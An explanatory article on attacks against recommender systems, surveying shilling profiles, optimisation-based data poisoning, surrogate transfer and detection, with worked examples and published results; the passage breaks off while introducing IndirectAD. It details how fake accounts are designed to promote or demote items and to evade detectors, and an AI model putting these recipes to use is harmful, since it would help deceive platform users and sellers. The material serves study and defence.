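# Security vulnerabilities and adversarial attacks on recommender systems

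## What do recommender systems do, and why attack them?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, songs, products) for each user by predicting what that user will engage with. Recommenders fill the home page of a streaming service, the "you may also like" row in an online shop and most of a social media feed. They base their predictions on records of what people clicked, watched, bought, rated or skipped. Almost anyone can open an account on these services and add to those records, so people with something to gain can add false behaviour. The study of recommender security covers this kind of manipulation and the theft of the model or the data behind it.

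### From click to recommendation

A large service cannot run an elaborate model on every item each time somebody opens the app, so it narrows the choice in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training industrial recommenders, describes the usual stages. Candidate generation picks a small set from what may be billions of items, a ranking model scores that set, and a re-ranking step adjusts the order for business aims such as diversity and revenue. The service then shows the list, records how the user responds, and retrains the model on the response.

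X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually open example because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release of the "For You" feed step by step. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Filters remove posts that are more than 48 hours old, that the user has already seen, or that carry a safety flag. For each remaining post a ranking model estimates 15 probabilities, such as the chance that this viewer will like it, reply to it or repost it. A weighted sum of those estimates gives the post its basic score. The documentation that X (2026) published with its May 2026 code keeps the same formula:

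$$\text{score} = \sum (\text{weight} \times \text{probability of the action})$$

The actions include blocks, mutes and reports, which have negative weights. Suppose a like has weight 1, a reply 10 and a report −100 (invented figures). A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a report scores 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0, so the small chance of a report cancels the contributions of the like and the reply.

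Outsiders can write to this pipeline in several places. Their likes and viewing time go into the behavioural record. Their follows feed a reputation score that X calculates from the network of who follows whom, and the 2025 ranking model takes that score as an input. Outsiders also write the posts that become candidates, and in a shop the sellers supply the titles and photographs. A model that learns to predict user reports from past ones will also learn from those filed in bad faith. To change the weights, filters or code directly, however, an attacker needs an insider or a break-in.

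How soon a false click has an effect depends on how often the service retrains. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, described a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that streams clicks and likes into training and updates the live model every few minutes. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) reports that another recommender takes a median of 45 minutes, and 60 minutes at the 99th percentile, to learn from a user's action and put the updated model into service. *Memory Layer* (2026) covers only the final step, sending updates from the training machines to the live service, and cuts it from about five minutes to about twenty seconds. Fast retraining lets a service follow trends, but it also leaves less time to notice false activity before it affects real users. Sona's fraud and bot filters remove some of this activity before training.

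### Learning from other people's behaviour

The classic way to predict taste is collaborative filtering, which relies on the recorded behaviour of other users and needs to know nothing about the items. As Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, explain, the platform keeps a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. The entries may be explicit, like star ratings, or implicit, like clicks. Here is the table for an imaginary shop with four customers:

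| | Tent | Camp stove | Cookbook | Saucepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Ana has not rated the saucepan. A user-based method finds the row most like hers, which is Ben's, and predicts that she would give the saucepan a 2. An item-based method compares columns instead. The saucepan's ratings are similar to the cookbook's, and Ana gave the cookbook a 1, so this method also predicts a low rating.

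Real tables are much larger and almost entirely blank. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses data on two million Netflix users and about 7,000 titles, which would make a table of 14 billion cells. Matrix factorisation compresses such a table by giving each user *u* a short list of numbers, the vector *p<sub>u</sub>*, and each item *i* a vector *q<sub>i</sub>* of the same length. The predicted preference is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

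Say Ana's vector is (2, 0.5) and the saucepan's is (0.5, 2). The prediction is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the tent's vector is (2.4, 0.1), the same sum gives 4.85, close to the 5 that Ana awarded it. In this example the first number seems to stand for camping and the second for cooking, but nobody enters those meanings. Training starts from arbitrary vectors and adjusts them, over and over, to shrink the total squared error on the ratings *r<sub>ui</sub>* that the shop already has:

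$$\sum_{\text{known } (u,i)} \left(r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i\right)^2$$

Most versions add a penalty that keeps the numbers small. This sum matters for security because all users share its item vectors. Everyone who rates the saucepan affects its vector, which is then used in the prediction for Ana, so an attacker can change what Ana sees without access to her account.

Netflix relied on matrix factorisation about ten years ago and has since replaced it. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that going back would cut engagement by 4%, which is perhaps less than one would guess. X still uses dot products in its retrieval stage, which computes one vector from a user's history of engagement and one for each post, then fetches the posts with the highest dot products. Its ranking stage uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which also learns from users' past behaviour.

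### What placement is worth, and to whom

The simplest reason to attack a recommender is that people are more likely to choose what it shows them. Few people scroll far, and on the Netflix home page most users engage with the five-by-five block of titles at the top left. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, estimate that showing a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it.

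In the same study, a user to whom Netflix recommended a title was much more likely to watch it than an average user who never saw the recommendation. Exposure alone explained 6.8% of the gap. Another 51.3% came from the first user's existing taste for that sort of title, and 41.9% from recommendations working better on the people Netflix aims them at. Even if a recommendation tripled the chance of watching, a user with very little interest in the title would still be unlikely to watch it. An attacker therefore has reason to care who sees the item, and researchers study attacks on chosen groups as well as on all users. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Shao and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an attack on a platform's female users.

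Sellers have the most obvious motive, since they profit when their own product rises in the recommendations or a competitor's falls. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, a survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), describes individual vendors as the typical source of such attacks, and rival platforms as the suspected source when the aim is to make all of a service's recommendations worse. Fraudsters may have no product of their own, but some sell followers and reviews to people who do, and others want traffic for a scam. Political campaigns want to spread their message or suppress an opponent's. States can want the same in another country, and have the resources to maintain accounts for years before using them.

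Technical papers tend to assert these motives more than they document them. For instance, Mao and colleagues say that the fake accounts that spread misinformation on Facebook and Twitter can be regarded as poisoned data. That is reasonable, but it does not show that the people running the accounts intended to retrain a recommender.

### Threat models

A system's security can be judged only against a specified attacker. A threat model is a statement of what that attacker wants, knows and can do.

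Attackers may want to promote a target item, demote it, degrade the recommendations for everyone, or steal something. These goals fit the general vocabulary for attacks on machine learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Promotion and demotion violate a system's integrity, degrading everyone's recommendations attacks its availability, and theft compromises privacy, which in this vocabulary includes the secrecy of the model itself. *Spattack* (2025), a paper on recommenders trained on users' own devices, argues that targeted attacks do more harm in practice than general degradation because they can go unnoticed. That seems right for a shop, where a general collapse in quality would show up in sales but the promotion of one undeserving product would not.

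NIST distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the design of the model. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and uses the service through its ordinary interface. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. White-box assumptions mostly serve to test a defence against the worst case. Black-box conditions are more realistic for an outsider, and *AlignPoison* (2026) gives one example. Its attacker can add a limited number of invented user histories to the training data, query the recommender and read the answers, and browse the full catalogue. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters, overall statistics on item popularity, or the histories of real users.

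Papers disagree about how much data they should assume the attacker has. Mao and colleagues assume access to part of it, because some Amazon and Steam data are already public. The attacker uses that part to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real recommender, and plans the attack on it. *Spattack* argues that attackers often can't get even a substantial portion of the interaction table. How much they can get depends largely on the platform, and a public dataset is only a snapshot of one. When a paper reports a successful attack, one of the first things to check is what share of the data its attacker has.

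X has given outsiders partial knowledge of its recommender by publishing some of its code. The code released in 2025 had all 30 ranking weights set to zero, so outsiders could see which kinds of engagement the model predicts but not which of them X rewards. In August 2026, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company released far more code, along with parameters for weighing the signals. It held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so as not to help spammers evade them. The weights are useful to attackers too, since anyone buying fake engagement would want to know which kinds count most. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis of the 2023 release in which one reply counted as much as 27 likes.

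*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) measures an attacker's capability by the number of fake profiles and the number of items each one interacts with. A fake profile is an account the attacker controls, together with the ratings, clicks or follows it produces, whether random or carefully composed. Platforms limit how many accounts one device or internet address can register, and each account takes money and labour to maintain. A seller or publisher also controls the text and images of their own items. An insider, or an intruder with an insider's password, might alter the model or its source code directly, without needing fake accounts.

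All of these are assumptions that researchers choose. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* that the field still does not fully understand what attackers can do.

### Poisoning, evasion and extraction

Data poisoning adds or alters training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose the saucepan's maker opens one account in the shop and copies Ben's ratings, except that the saucepan gets a 5. Ana now has two equally close neighbours, one who gave the saucepan a 2 and one who gave it a 5. If the shop averages their ratings, her predicted rating for the saucepan rises from 2 to 3.5.

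Evasion leaves the trained model alone and changes what goes into it. A spammer rewords a post until the spam filter lets it through.

An extraction attack takes information out of the recommender. For example, a competitor can submit thousands of invented viewing histories, save the recommendation lists it returns, and train a copy on them. The copy has commercial value, and an attacker can also use it as the surrogate for a later poisoning attack.

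NIST classifies an attack as poisoning if it happens during training and as evasion if it happens once the model is in use. This distinction is harder to apply to recommenders that retrain within the hour. When a seller rewrites a listing, the new wording is an input to the current model, and the clicks it attracts will be used to train the next one.

### Poisoning ratio and hit ratio

Nearly every experiment on poisoning uses two fractions. The poisoning ratio measures the size of the attack as the number of attacker's accounts divided by the number of accounts in the training data. On a platform with one million users, a ratio of 1% means 10,000 fake accounts, and 0.05% means 500. The imaginary shop, with one fake account to four real customers, has a higher ratio than any real attacker could hope to reach. A low ratio makes an attack cheaper, but Mao and colleagues caution that the platform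 may still detect the accounts by their behaviour.

The hit ratio, HR@k, measures the effect as the share of genuine users whose top *k* recommendations include the target item. If the saucepan is in the top 20 for 2,000 of 100,000 genuine users, HR@20 is 2%. Values of *k* around 20 suit a page like Netflix's, where most engagement happens in the first 25 places. HR@20 gives first and twentieth place equal weight, so some papers add measures that give more credit to higher positions. It also counts every appearance, whether or not the user clicks or buys.

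## How do fake accounts change what others see?

Every fake profile adds a row to the ratings table. In the early 2000s, researchers designed these rows by hand and called the attack shilling, after the shill, an accomplice who poses as a satisfied customer. Their designs look crude now, but current attacks developed from them.

### The parts of a fake profile

*Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, a set of textbook slides, divides a fake profile into four parts and notes that attacks differ mainly in how they fill them. To promote the target item, the attacker gives it the highest rating the site allows, and to demote it, the lowest. Early papers call these "push" and "nuke" attacks. The attacker also rates a few items chosen to make the account resemble the users it is meant to influence. Filler items, usually picked at random, give the account enough ratings to overlap with many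 genuine accounts. The attacker leaves the remaining items blank, as a real user would.

Suppose Ana, the customer from the imaginary shop, also uses a film site. She has rated films A, B and C but not film T, and two genuine users have tastes close to hers. The distributor of T opens three accounts, copies Ana's ratings into each and gives T a 5:

| | A | B | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
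| Genuine neighbour | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Genuine neighbour | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Three fake profiles | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If the site gives Ana's neighbours equal weight, its prediction for her is 2.0 before the attack. Afterwards, with five neighbours, it is (2 + 2 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 3.8. If the site used only the three nearest neighbours, the prediction would rise to 5.0, because the fakes match Ana exactly and would take all three places.

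This attacker has a copy of Ana's ratings, which few real attackers would have. Some of the first experiments made a similar assumption. O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues (2004), in *Collaborative Recommendation*, asked how accurate recommendations remain when some ratings are false, and how far false ratings can move a prediction. Using several real-world datasets, they moved predictions both up and down. According to Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, the fake profiles in these experiments were whole genuine profiles with a high rating for the target added. They considered this the least practical of the known attacks because it requires so much knowledge. The experiments do show that the recommendation method is unstable, and O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, later found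 that attacks can succeed even when the attacker knows little about the domain.

### Five recipes

Mobasher and colleagues split the price of an attack into knowledge cost, the effort of finding out about the system and its users, and execution cost, the effort of entering the profiles. Software can enter ratings quickly, but a site can limit how fast a new account may rate things, so short profiles are more practical than long ones. The best-known recipes differ mostly in knowledge cost. The first four appear here in the form that promotes an item, and love/hate in the form that demotes one:

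| Attack | Chosen items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Ratings scattered around the site's overall mean | Roughly how generous raters are |
| Average | None | Ratings scattered around each item's own mean | The mean rating of each filler item |
| Bandwagon | Best-sellers, with the top rating | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Favourites of one group, with the top rating | The lowest rating | What that group likes |
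| Love/hate | None | The top rating | Nothing |

*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) introduced the random and average attacks. The average attack is stronger because people's ratings of a film tend to cluster around its mean. A fake profile that gives a much-loved film about 4.3 and a flop about 1.8 will correlate with more genuine users than one that scatters its ratings of both around 3.6. Attackers may be able to find each film's mean rating easily. MovieLens, the film site run by Lam and Riedl's laboratory, displayed mean ratings to its users, and the Internet Movie Database publishes its own.

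An attacker who can't get items' mean ratings can use a best-seller list. A few blockbusters receive a large share of all ratings, so a bandwagon profile that includes them overlaps with a large share of users. Mobasher and colleagues (2005) suggest *The Da Vinci Code* as one such book. The segment attack targets a narrower audience. In their example, a children's fantasy writer would much rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books, so her fake profiles pair her book with others those fans like.

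### What a hundred accounts could do

Lam and Riedl tested their two attacks on MovieLens data with 7,463 users, 3,404 films and 999,799 ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. They chose 22 target films, from future releases to long-standing favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles, a poisoning ratio of 0.3% to 1.3%. Each fake account rated every film on the site, because the user-based method they tested discounts the similarity between users with few ratings in common. A profile with few ratings would therefore have had little influence.

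This method also corrects for the fact that some people rate more generously than others:

$$p_{ui} = \bar{r}_u + \frac{\sum_v w_{uv}\,(r_{vi} - \bar{r}_v)}{\sum_v |w_{uv}|}$$

Here *r̄<sub>u</sub>* is the average of user *u*'s ratings, *w<sub>uv</sub>* is the similarity of users *u* and *v*, and the sums run over the 20 most similar users who have rated item *i*. To predict Ana's rating, the site starts from her average and adds how far above or below their own averages her neighbours rated the film.

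The usual measure of success is the prediction shift, the average change in the predicted rating of the target. (With five neighbours, the shift in Ana's example is 1.8.) Lam and Riedl report these shifts for promotion:

| Method under attack | Attack | 25 fakes | 50 fakes | 100 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| User-based | Average | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
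| Item-based | Random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Twenty-five fake accounts among more than seven thousand raised the user-based predictions by a full point. The effect on recommendation lists was larger. Before the attack, users' top 40 lists contained an average of 0.57 of the 22 target films. An average attack with 100 profiles raised that number about twentyfold, to roughly 11.5 films, more than a quarter of the list. Attacks meant to demote films also worked, but they shifted predictions less, by up to 0.96 points.

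A larger neighbourhood dilutes the fakes when Ana's site consults five users instead of three, but it made very little difference when Lam and Riedl repeated some tests with 500 neighbours in place of 20. The larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack. They don't explain this, but one possible reason is that the formula only uses neighbours who have rated the film in question. One of the target films had 17 ratings, so 100 fakes would outnumber its genuine raters by about six to one, whatever the neighbourhood size.

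Obscure films were the easiest to push into users' top 40 under the user-based method. This is a problem for shops, because a new product has few ratings when promotion is worth most. Lam and Riedl suggest giving new items initial ratings from critics or trusted volunteers. A long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films on the site, but Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of this and found none.

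The damage might also outlast the fake accounts. Lam and Riedl cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a manipulated prediction tended to move their own rating towards it. Those ratings come from genuine accounts, so they would stay in the table after the site deleted the fakes.

### Low ratings and high leverage

*Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), by Mobasher and colleagues at DePaul University, compared a wider set of attacks. It used a smaller MovieLens dataset, with 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, where an attack of 1% means about ten accounts. Against the user-based method, an average attack could raise a film's predicted rating from the mean of 3.6 to the top of the scale, and each fake profile had to rate only 3% of the catalogue, about 50 films. The bandwagon attack shifted predictions almost as far with a single blockbuster in each profile. At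 an attack size of 10%, it had a higher hit ratio than the average attack, so it put the film on at least as many users' lists, using knowledge that is easier to get.

For demotion, the love/hate attack lowered user-based predictions by almost twice as much as the average attack, even though it requires no knowledge. The formula helps explain why. A love/hate profile that gives 5 to fifty films and 1 to the target has an average of 4.9, so its rating of the target enters the sum as −3.9. In an average attack, the fillers have a mean of about 3.6, so the same rating enters as roughly −2.5. Love/hate was less effective for promotion. At an attack size of 10%, it shifted predictions by only a little over one point, less than the random attack did.

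A more careful attacker can get the same leverage when promoting an item. The popular attack gives a 2 to popular films that are well liked, a 1 to popular films that are less liked, and a 5 to the target. The profile still agrees with genuine users about which films are better, but its average rating is so low that the 5 counts as about 3.5 points above average. With profiles of 100 items and an attack size of 2%, the popular attack reached an HR@10 of 65% against the user-based method, compared with 3% for an average attack of the same size. The attacker has to know, or guess, which formula the site uses.

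### Why comparing items helped, and for how long

In Lam and Riedl's experiments, the random attack barely changed the item-based method's predictions, and the average attack changed them about a third as much as it changed the user-based method's. The item-based method predicts Ana's rating of T by averaging her own ratings, weighting each by how similar that film's column is to T's. Suppose T has a similarity of 0.2 to film A, which she gave a 5, and 0.8 to film C, which she gave a 1. The prediction is (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 1.8.

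The fake 5s for T are not in that sum. They can affect only the similarities, and genuine users supply most of the ratings in a typical column. The random attack was so badly suited to this method that when Lam and Riedl used it to demote films, the films' predicted ratings rose slightly. Lam and Riedl were unsure why, and they advised operators to prefer item-based methods.

But fake profiles can also change similarities. If they raised T's similarity to film A from 0.2 to 0.8, Ana's prediction would rise to (0.8 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) / 1.6 = 3.0. To target one person this way, an attacker would have to know her favourites. Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack to target a whole group whose favourites are easy to guess.

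The low filler ratings affect which films the target appears similar to. To compare two films, the item-based method takes each user's ratings of both, subtracts that user's average from each, and multiplies the results. If a fake profile gives a 5 to the target and to three horror films, and a 1 to sixteen fillers, its average is 1.8. The target and a horror film then contribute 3.2 × 3.2 = 10.24, which raises their similarity, while the target and a filler contribute 3.2 × (−0.8) = −2.56, which lowers it. In an average attack, most filler ratings are fairly close to the profile's own average, so the products are small and the target does not come to resemble any particular group of films.

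Mobasher and colleagues tested the idea on people who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The attack affected these horror fans much more than users in general. It had a weaker effect on the larger group who had liked only two of the five films, and a second test with Harrison Ford's films gave similar results. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2006) reports that about ten fake accounts, a 1% attack, raised the item-based algorithm's predicted rating for horror fans by 0.6.

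The same attack shifted the user-based method further, so the item-based method was still more robust, but by a smaller margin than before. For each attack and method, Williams and colleagues chose the number of fillers that produced the largest shift. A real attacker would have to find that number by trial and error, so 0.6 is closer to the attacker's best case than to a typical result. Still, the advice to prefer item-based methods had held up only against attacks aimed at all users.

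### Why the templates became easy to spot

Lam and Riedl did not try to hide their fake accounts, and acknowledged that an operator could find them by looking for users who had rated an unreasonable number of films, such as 3,404. Monitoring overall accuracy would be a much less effective way to detect the attacks, since none raised the system's average error by more than 0.023 of a point.

Fake accounts with fewer ratings can evade a detector that only counts ratings, but the fixed pattern behind them can still reveal them. An account in a segment attack gives the films it favours the highest rating and everything else the lowest, four points apart. Filler films picked at random include obscure titles that few people watch, whereas genuine users mostly rate films they chose to see. Williams and colleagues trained a classifier on two traits: the gap between a user's top ratings and the rest,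 and how far the user's ratings of seldom-rated films differ from the average. It caught every fake in a 1% segment attack, though it had been trained on attacks of the same type.

Fake profiles also resemble each other. Fifty profiles generated by the same method correlate more closely than those of fifty unrelated real users would, and a detector can search for such clusters without knowing the method. Cheng and Hurley (2009), in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, responded with attack profiles that differ from one another. Other attackers can use popular films as filler items, since real viewers tend to rate popular films too.

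However, Williams and colleagues point out that more realistic fake profiles bias recommendations less, so the attacker needs more of them, and a large attack is itself conspicuous. Filling in a template by hand is a poor way to balance influence against disguise, and later attackers used an optimisation algorithm to choose the ratings.

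## How few fake accounts does an attack need?

An attacker who plans each rating needs fewer accounts than one who fills in a template. Since about 2016, researchers have treated this planning as an optimisation problem, in which software searches for the fake ratings that help the target item most. Even so, Mao and colleagues report that people often play down the threat because attacks typically need fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users. The evidence for that figure is mixed, partly because studies make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and define success differently.

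### Optimising the fake ratings

The attacker chooses the fake data first, and the platform then trains its model on genuine and fake data together. The best choice of fake data therefore depends on the outcome of training that has not happened yet. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

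$$\min_{\hat{X}} \; L_{\text{adv}}(R_{\theta^*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ L_{\text{train}}(X, R_\theta) + L_{\text{train}}(\hat{X}, \hat{R}_\theta) \right]$$

*X* is the table of genuine users' clicks, with 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and *X̂* holds the rows that the attacker adds. *θ* stands for all the numbers that training adjusts, such as the user and item vectors. *R<sub>θ</sub>* and *R̂<sub>θ</sub>* are the model's predicted scores for genuine and fake users, and *L*<sub>train</sub> measures how far those predictions are from the data. The right-hand side describes ordinary training, which finds the parameters *θ\** that minimise the total error. The left-hand side describes the attacker's search for the *X̂* that minimises *L*<sub>adv</sub>, a measure of how badly the attack is doing.

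The attacker really wants a high hit ratio, but the hit ratio is awkward to optimise because it changes only when the target enters or leaves somebody's list. To promote item *k*, Tang and colleagues use a smoother substitute:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{u} \log \frac{e^{r_{uk}}}{\sum_i e^{r_{ui}}}$$

Suppose a shop sells three items and predicts scores of 2, 3 and 1 for one user, where 2 is the target's score. The fraction is about 0.24, and this user adds 1.41 to the loss. If the target's score rises to 4, the fraction becomes 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.35. Any small rise in the target's score lowers the loss a little, so the software can use the loss to check whether a change helps.

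Tang and colleagues use gradient descent to design the fake profiles, because there are far too many possible sets to try them all. In one of their experiments, the attacker has 131 accounts and about 14,000 items to choose from, which makes a table of about 1.8 million cells to fill with a 0 or a 1. The software treats each cell as a continuous number, calculates which small changes would reduce the attack loss, makes them, and converts the cells back to 0 or 1.

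This still takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to retrain the model to update *θ\** after each change to the fake data. With 50 rounds of changes and 100 training steps per round, one attack takes 5,000 training steps. Calculating the gradient exactly also requires tracing the effect of the fake data back through all 100 steps in a round, which means storing a copy of the model's parameters at every step.

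### How the method developed

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, used optimisation to design attacks on matrix factorisation. They assume the attacker knows the platform's data, algorithm and settings, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The attacker can choose among several goals, such as raising a film's ratings while disturbing all other predictions as little as possible to avoid detection.

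Li and colleagues also designed a way for the attacker to give up some influence to make the fake users harder to detect. The strongest version of their attack picked each fake user's films at random, and a standard statistical test could distinguish those choices from genuine ones. Another version kept the fake ratings close to the mean and spread of each film's genuine ratings. It did slightly less damage, but the same test no longer found a difference.

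The next step was to aim at the recommendation list itself. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, argued that an attacker wastes effort by trying to change every predicted rating, and should concentrate on the genuine users who matter most to the target's predictions. The obvious way to find them is to delete one user, retrain, see what changes, and repeat for everyone. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model. For one rating, the estimated change in a prediction *r̂* is

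$$\frac{1}{|E|} \; (\nabla_\theta \hat{r})^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell$$

∇*ℓ* measures how strongly that rating pulls on the model's parameters. *H* describes the curvature of the training error, and its inverse converts that pull into how far the parameters would move if the rating were removed. ∇*r̂* then converts that movement into a change in the prediction. |*E*| is the number of ratings in the data. Adding the estimates for all of a user's ratings gives that user's influence.

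Fang and colleagues picked the 400 most influential users and built the fake profiles one at a time to win them over. Each fake user rated the target and 20 other items. They tested the attack on 11,534 users of Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, with and without a detector that had learned from examples of the same attack:

| Fake accounts | Share of genuine users | HR@10, no detector | HR@10, with detector |
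|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 35 | 0.3% | 6.43% | 2.42% |
| 58 | 0.5% | 22.62% | 4.74% |
| 115 | 1% | 44.15% | 18.31% |

Without a detector, 35 fake accounts raised the number of people whose recommendation lists included a randomly chosen business from about 17 to about 740. The attacker in these tests had every rating and knew the model's settings. Using influence functions to select which users to target added little, since optimising for all users with the same 35 accounts put the business on 6.19% of users' lists. But it worked much better than selecting 400 users at random, which gave 2.58%.

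Tang and colleagues then argued that earlier attacks, including these two, had left out part of the gradient. A fake click changes what genuine users see by changing the trained model, so a correct calculation has to include all of the click's effects on the model. In both papers' equations, an item's vector changes in response to a fake rating but the genuine users' vectors stay fixed, although retraining would change those too. To reduce the computation needed for the correction, Tang and colleagues traced the effect back through only the last few training steps. In a small test on synthetic data, tracing 5% of the steps gave an HR@10 of 37%, compared with 57% for tracing all of them.

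*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. The results were much weaker than those on Yelp. On MovieLens-1M, which has about 6,000 users, fake accounts equal to 5% of the users got a random film recommended to 0.99% of the genuine ones. About 300 fake accounts therefore reached about 60 real people, which was still 1.2 times the best result from earlier attacks. On data from the music site Last.fm, the same share of fake accounts made unpopular items reach 52.6 times as many users, but almost nobody had seen those items before, so even a small increase would produce a large multiple.

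### Attacking a hidden system

An outsider rarely knows which model a platform runs, so attackers usually optimise the fake profiles against a surrogate model and enter them on the real site. This can work because different recommenders learn from the same clicks. If many fake users who resemble Ana also click on the saucepan, most models will rank the saucepan higher for her. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that fake users designed to attack a nearest-neighbour method also worked against matrix factorisation and a neural network.

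Transfer can fail because the software exploits anything that lowers the attack loss on the surrogate, including quirks the real model doesn't share. Tang and colleagues tested transfer on Gowalla, a service where people recorded the places they visited. Their surrogate was WRMF (weighted regularised matrix factorisation), a form of matrix factorisation for clicks that treats each blank as weak evidence of disinterest. They used 131 fake accounts, 1% of the genuine number, to try to get any of five popular venues into users' top 50. The hit ratio rose from 10.1% to 14.1% when the victim also used WRMF, but only from 11.8% to 12.5% against a neural network. It rose from 15.0% to 25.5% against an item-based neighbour method, so a different type of model is not always safer.

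Xie and colleagues tried to make transfer more reliable with what they call sharpness-aware poisoning. They add a step to the optimisation:

$$\min_{\hat{X}} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L_{\text{adv}}(R_{\theta^* + \delta})$$

Training produces *θ\** as before, and *δ* is a change to those parameters no larger than *ε*. In each round, the software finds the *δ* that would hurt the attack most, applies it to the surrogate, and improves the fake profiles against this altered model. An ordinary attack may depend on the surrogate's exact parameters and lose much of its effect when they shift slightly. On a plot of the attack loss, such an attack sits at the bottom of a sharp dip, which gives the method its name. The extra step adds roughly 5% to the running time.

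Xie and colleagues applied it to several existing attacks, including Tang and colleagues', and used WRMF as the surrogate. The table gives the share of MovieLens-1M users who saw at least one of five target films in their top 20, with 60 fake accounts (1%):

| Victim model | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | With the sharpness step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR, which learns from pairs of items | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
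| LightGCN, a graph neural network | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL, an extension of LightGCN | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |

The step improved the hit ratio by about 5% when the victim was the same type of model as the surrogate and by about 30% when it was BPR or LightGCN, so it helped most where the attack had transferred poorly. Switching to a more elaborate surrogate did not have the same effect. When Xie and colleagues planned the original attack using LightGCN as the surrogate instead of WRMF, it worked better against LightGCN but worse against the other three models in the table.

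These gains are small in absolute terms. For BPR, 60 fake accounts brought one of the five films to about 84 more people. On a larger Amazon book dataset, with 52,643 users and 91,599 books, the improved attack raised the hit ratio from 0.16% to 0.19%, or about 17 more people for about 526 fake accounts.

The theory behind the method also assumes that the victim's parameters are close to the surrogate's. This is a strong assumption, because two recommenders can make identical predictions with very different parameters. For example, applying the same rotation to every user and item vector leaves all the dot products unchanged. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

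The attacks were also tested against three defences. One deletes suspected fake accounts, another adds helpful fake users, and the third trains the model to tolerate small disturbances to its vectors. Without a defence, the sharpness-aware version of Tang and colleagues' attack reached an HR@10 of 1.81% against BPR. The best defence cut this to 1.46%, which was still above the 1.25% that the original attack achieved without a defence. Against LightGCN, the sharpness-aware version also did better under the best defence than the original did without one.

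### Promoting one item through another

All these attacks are less effective at promoting unpopular items. In the Gowalla tests against WRMF, the fake accounts added 3.9 percentage points to the hit ratio of popular venues but only 1.8 points for venues in the less popular half. Lam and Riedl had found the opposite for user-based methods, where obscure films were the easiest to promote. Tang and colleagues suggest that unpopular items start further from genuine users in the model's vector space, so the attack has to move them a greater distance.

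Mao and colleagues' attack, IndirectAD, gets around this with a second item, called the trigger item, that the intended audience is more likely to accept. The name comes from Trojan attacks on image classifiers, in which a hidden pattern in a picture triggers the wrong label. IndirectAD promotes the trigger item while having fake users click on both items, so that the recommender learns to associate them.

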